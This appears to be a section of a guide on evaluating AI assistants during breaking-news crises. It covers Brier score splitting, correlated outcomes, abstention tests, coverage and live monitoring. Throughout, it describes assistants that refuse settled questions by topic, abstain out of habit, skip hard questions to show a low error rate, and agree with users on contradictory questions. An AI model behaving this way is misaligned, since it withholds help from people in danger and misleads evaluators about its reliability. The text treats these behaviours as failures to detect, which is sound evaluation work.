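Careful wording won't prevent every dispute. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four models the rules of 549 Polymarket questions that traders later disputed and 549 that they didn't. The best model identified which questions were disputed with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They suspect that disputes come mostly from changing facts, conflicting reports and late confirmation, all common in a crisis. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*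 that traders were arguing in June over whether an interim deal met a contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace.

AI can settle some of the questions. With web search, the best model agreed with almost 90% of the final rulings on 259 disputed questions. However, holders of a digital token made those rulings by vote, and such votes can be wrong. Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 of their automatically settled questions and found four errors. In two of these, the system should have discarded the question because the required data never appeared. Checking by hand took 13 minutes a question, so 300 questions would take one person about 65 hours. That seems worth the time for a test that decides whether a product is released.

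Some questions will still be in dispute. The evaluator should score the assistants under each possible answer to those questions. If the answers change which assistant scores higher, the test hasn't shown which one is better.

### Splitting the Brier score

The perfectly calibrated assistant that gives 10% to every rumour has a Brier score of 0.09 but doesn't help anyone tell true rumours from false ones. An evaluator can reveal this by splitting the score with a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 (not the Murphy who screened search results above).

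Put all the answers that gave the same probability into one group. Then

Brier score = calibration error − separation + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability the assistant gave each group of questions and the share of that group's events that happened. Separation, which forecasters usually call resolution, is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, o. Both averages weight each group by its size. Uncertainty is o(1 − o), which the assistant can't change.

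The table compares three assistants on the same 100 rumours, ten of which are true:

| What the assistant says | Calibration error | Separation | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 90% to ten rumours (nine true), about 1% to the other ninety (one true) | 0 | 0.071 | 0.09 | 0.019 |
| 50% to the same ten, 30% to the same ninety | 0.091 | 0.071 | 0.09 | 0.110 |

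The assistant in the bottom row has the worst Brier score, but it sorted true rumours from false ones exactly as well as the assistant above it. A developer could lower its score to about 0.019 by fitting a correction curve to its past answers. A curve can't help an assistant that always says 10%, because every rumour gets the same probability. A developer who chose between these two on Brier score alone would keep the one that always says 10%, which is useless for sorting rumours.

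Looking only at calibration is no better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. Giving each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others has worse calibration but a better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

Rare and common events also need separate scores, because an assistant could miss every rare attack and still get a better average score than one that predicts them all. In a test where half the events have a 50% chance and half have a 5% chance, predicting the rare events perfectly improves the average Brier score by only 0.024. A modest improvement on the 50% events, from 0.25 to 0.15, improves the average by 0.05.

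### How many crises are enough

Suppose an assistant gives 80% to each of 100 events and 70 of them happen. If the events are independent, the standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves the result, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

The result is 10 percentage points low, or 2.5 standard errors. A calibrated assistant would do this badly only about once in a hundred such tests, so overconfidence is a likely explanation.

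If all 100 events come from one war, the evidence is much weaker, because one decision to call off an offensive can change dozens of outcomes together. With an average correlation of 0.2 between outcomes, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8, and the standard error rises to 0.18. The same shortfall is then only about 0.55 standard errors, which is not unusual. The evaluator effectively has about five independent events instead of 100. With ten questions from each of ten unrelated crises, and the same correlation inside each crisis, the shortfall would be 1.5 standard errors.

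Nobody knows the true correlation in advance, so it's easier to resample. The evaluator draws whole crises at random, with replacement, keeping all the questions from each, and recomputes the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the score is. Fan and colleagues did this with 45 groups of related conflicts. With only three or four crises, the method is unreliable, and the evaluator should report that the test was too small.

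When the outcomes being forecast depend on each other, a test can also reward reckless guessing. A model that treats a toss-up election as certain, and bases every other forecast on that guess, will score very well half the time. If a developer compares many models, one that got lucky in this way may well rank first. Testing on several separate crises makes that luck harder to repeat.

Detecting rare errors takes the most data. An assistant that wrongly says "no" 3% of the time would still answer 100 independent questions without a false denial about once in 20 tries. Before letting an assistant say "no" whenever it puts the chance of an event below 1%, a developer would want about 300 independent cases in which it did so without a mistake. Few developers will have that many cases from real crises.

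### What an abstention rate shows

A model may abstain often because it was offered that reply, rather than because it is careful. In Moon's November 2026 test of small open models on trivia, adding a line that offered "I abstain" as a reply raised abstention from 20% to 91%, while raising the stated threshold barely changed it.

Without the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points. One model made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of questions, such as declining to answer at a low threshold and then answering at a higher one. With no threshold or scoring rule, the extra line still raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

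A lack of room to respond may explain the result for the models that, with the extra line, were already abstaining on 93% of the questions at the 50% threshold, but it doesn't explain the results for four other models in the study. Those models abstained on between 38% and 66% of the questions with the extra line, and the higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points.

A high abstention rate may show only that the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply. To learn whether the risk affects a model's abstentions, an evaluator has to ask the same questions at several thresholds and check that abstentions rise with the threshold, and that the model never answers a question at 90% that it declined at 50%. A similar test for breaking news compares abstentions over time. Abstentions about the bridge should be common when only a rumour exists and nearly vanish once the port authority has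 confirmed the damage. If the rate is the same at both times, the abstentions don't depend on the evidence.

Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters and answered short factual questions without searching. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. Moon's results are therefore a reason to run this check on a current assistant, but they are a poor basis for predicting its result.

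### Scores that skip the hard questions

Abstaining can also make the error rate misleadingly low. With the extra line, Moon's models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions and got 81% to 84% of those right. When they had to answer every question, they got 35% to 61% right. A leaderboard that ignores unanswered questions would show a large improvement, even though the models left more than 90% of the questions unanswered.

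Evaluations should report coverage, the share of questions answered, next to the error rate. Suppose one assistant answers 90 of 100 questions and gets nine wrong, while another answers only the ten easiest and gets none wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, they score 81 − 9k and 10. The first assistant does better as long as k is below about 7.9, but someone who saw only the error rates, 10% and 0%, would pick the second whatever the value of k.

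The evaluator should also measure coverage separately for questions that the saved news could answer and those it couldn't. Suppose it could answer 60 out of 100. An assistant that commits on exactly those 60 behaves well, but one that commits on 30 of them and guesses on 30 of the others also has 60% coverage. When the assistant gives probabilities, averaging its score over only the questions it chose to answer has the same weakness, so the evaluator should penalize each abstention according to what the user would otherwise have believed.

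### Bare refusals, rewording and languages

Testers should count bare refusals separately, which they can do with the kind of grader proposed for training. The test should include long-settled questions with alarming words, such as whether John F. Kennedy was assassinated, because refusing to answer one means the assistant is reacting to the topic.

Asking about an event and its opposite exposes faults in yes-or-no answers as well as in probabilities. An assistant that answers "yes" both to "Is the airport open?" and to "Is the airport closed?" is agreeing with the user. Another check is to ask about the same event with different deadlines, since it should never be less likely to happen by a later date than by an earlier one. Polymarket's traders broke that rule by more than two percentage points on only 0.6% of the occasions that Fan and colleagues examined, and it is reasonable to hold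 an assistant to the same standard.

Small changes in format are also worth testing, since frightened people ask for short answers. Moon trained a model to abstain, and at a threshold of 75% it answered only 1% of the questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question raised that to at least 93%. A developer who had tested only the original wording would have released a model that rarely abstained when users asked for short answers.

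Audits have found lower accuracy in Hindi than in other languages, so testers should ask the same question in the same minute in English and in the languages spoken near the event. A native speaker should check the translations, because a word like "strike" can easily be mistranslated as a labour dispute. Testers should compare the kind of answer as well as its accuracy, since an assistant that reports the evidence in English but refuses in Ukrainian is failing the people closest to the danger.

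### Watching a live crisis

During a real crisis, the evaluator can see when the product goes wrong even without knowing most of the answers yet. Asking the live product a fixed set of perhaps 30 questions every half hour is enough to start with. The questions should cover the main event, a few circulating rumours, official orders such as evacuations, and some long-settled facts as controls.

The most useful number is the delay between the first solid report of an event and the product's first correct answer about it. For Maduro's capture, that delay lasted hours in at least one product. The team should also track how often the product searches and opens pages. A sudden drop means it is answering from memory and will probably start to deny that real events happened.

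The first credible news alert is a better trigger for monitoring than market prices, even though it comes later. A day ahead, prices would have missed 44% of the conflict events in the Polymarket study.

Someone on duty needs the authority to act on the results of the checks. That person might require a search for every question about the event, stop the product from giving percentages, or add a notice to the system prompt. Every notice needs an expiry time so that it doesn't outlast the uncertainty. Meta's generic reply about the attempt to kill Donald Trump stayed in place too long.

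The team should save the pages and the product's answers from the first hour onwards, because they will be the material for the next test. These are the failures to look for, before release and during a crisis:

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Later news got into the frozen pages | Much better scores on replayed crises than on live questions of the same kind |
| The model remembers the outcome | An advantage over an older model that shrinks sharply for crises after the newer model's cutoff |
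| "Not yet" counted as "no" | Scores that change if the evaluator waits another week to settle |
| Disputed outcomes decide the result | A different winner when those questions settle the other way |
| Calibrated but uninformative numbers | Separation near zero, and the same probability before and after confirmation |
| Too few independent crises | A result that disappears when the evaluator leaves out one war |
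| Abstaining out of habit | A rate that hardly changes with the stakes or the evidence |
| Avoiding hard questions | A low error rate with low coverage |
| Refusing by topic | Bare refusals on long-settled facts |
| Agreeing with the user | "Yes" to a question and to its opposite |
| Search has stopped working | Fewer opened pages, then denials of confirmed events |
| An outdated notice in the prompt | The same cautious reply hours after officials have settled the matter |
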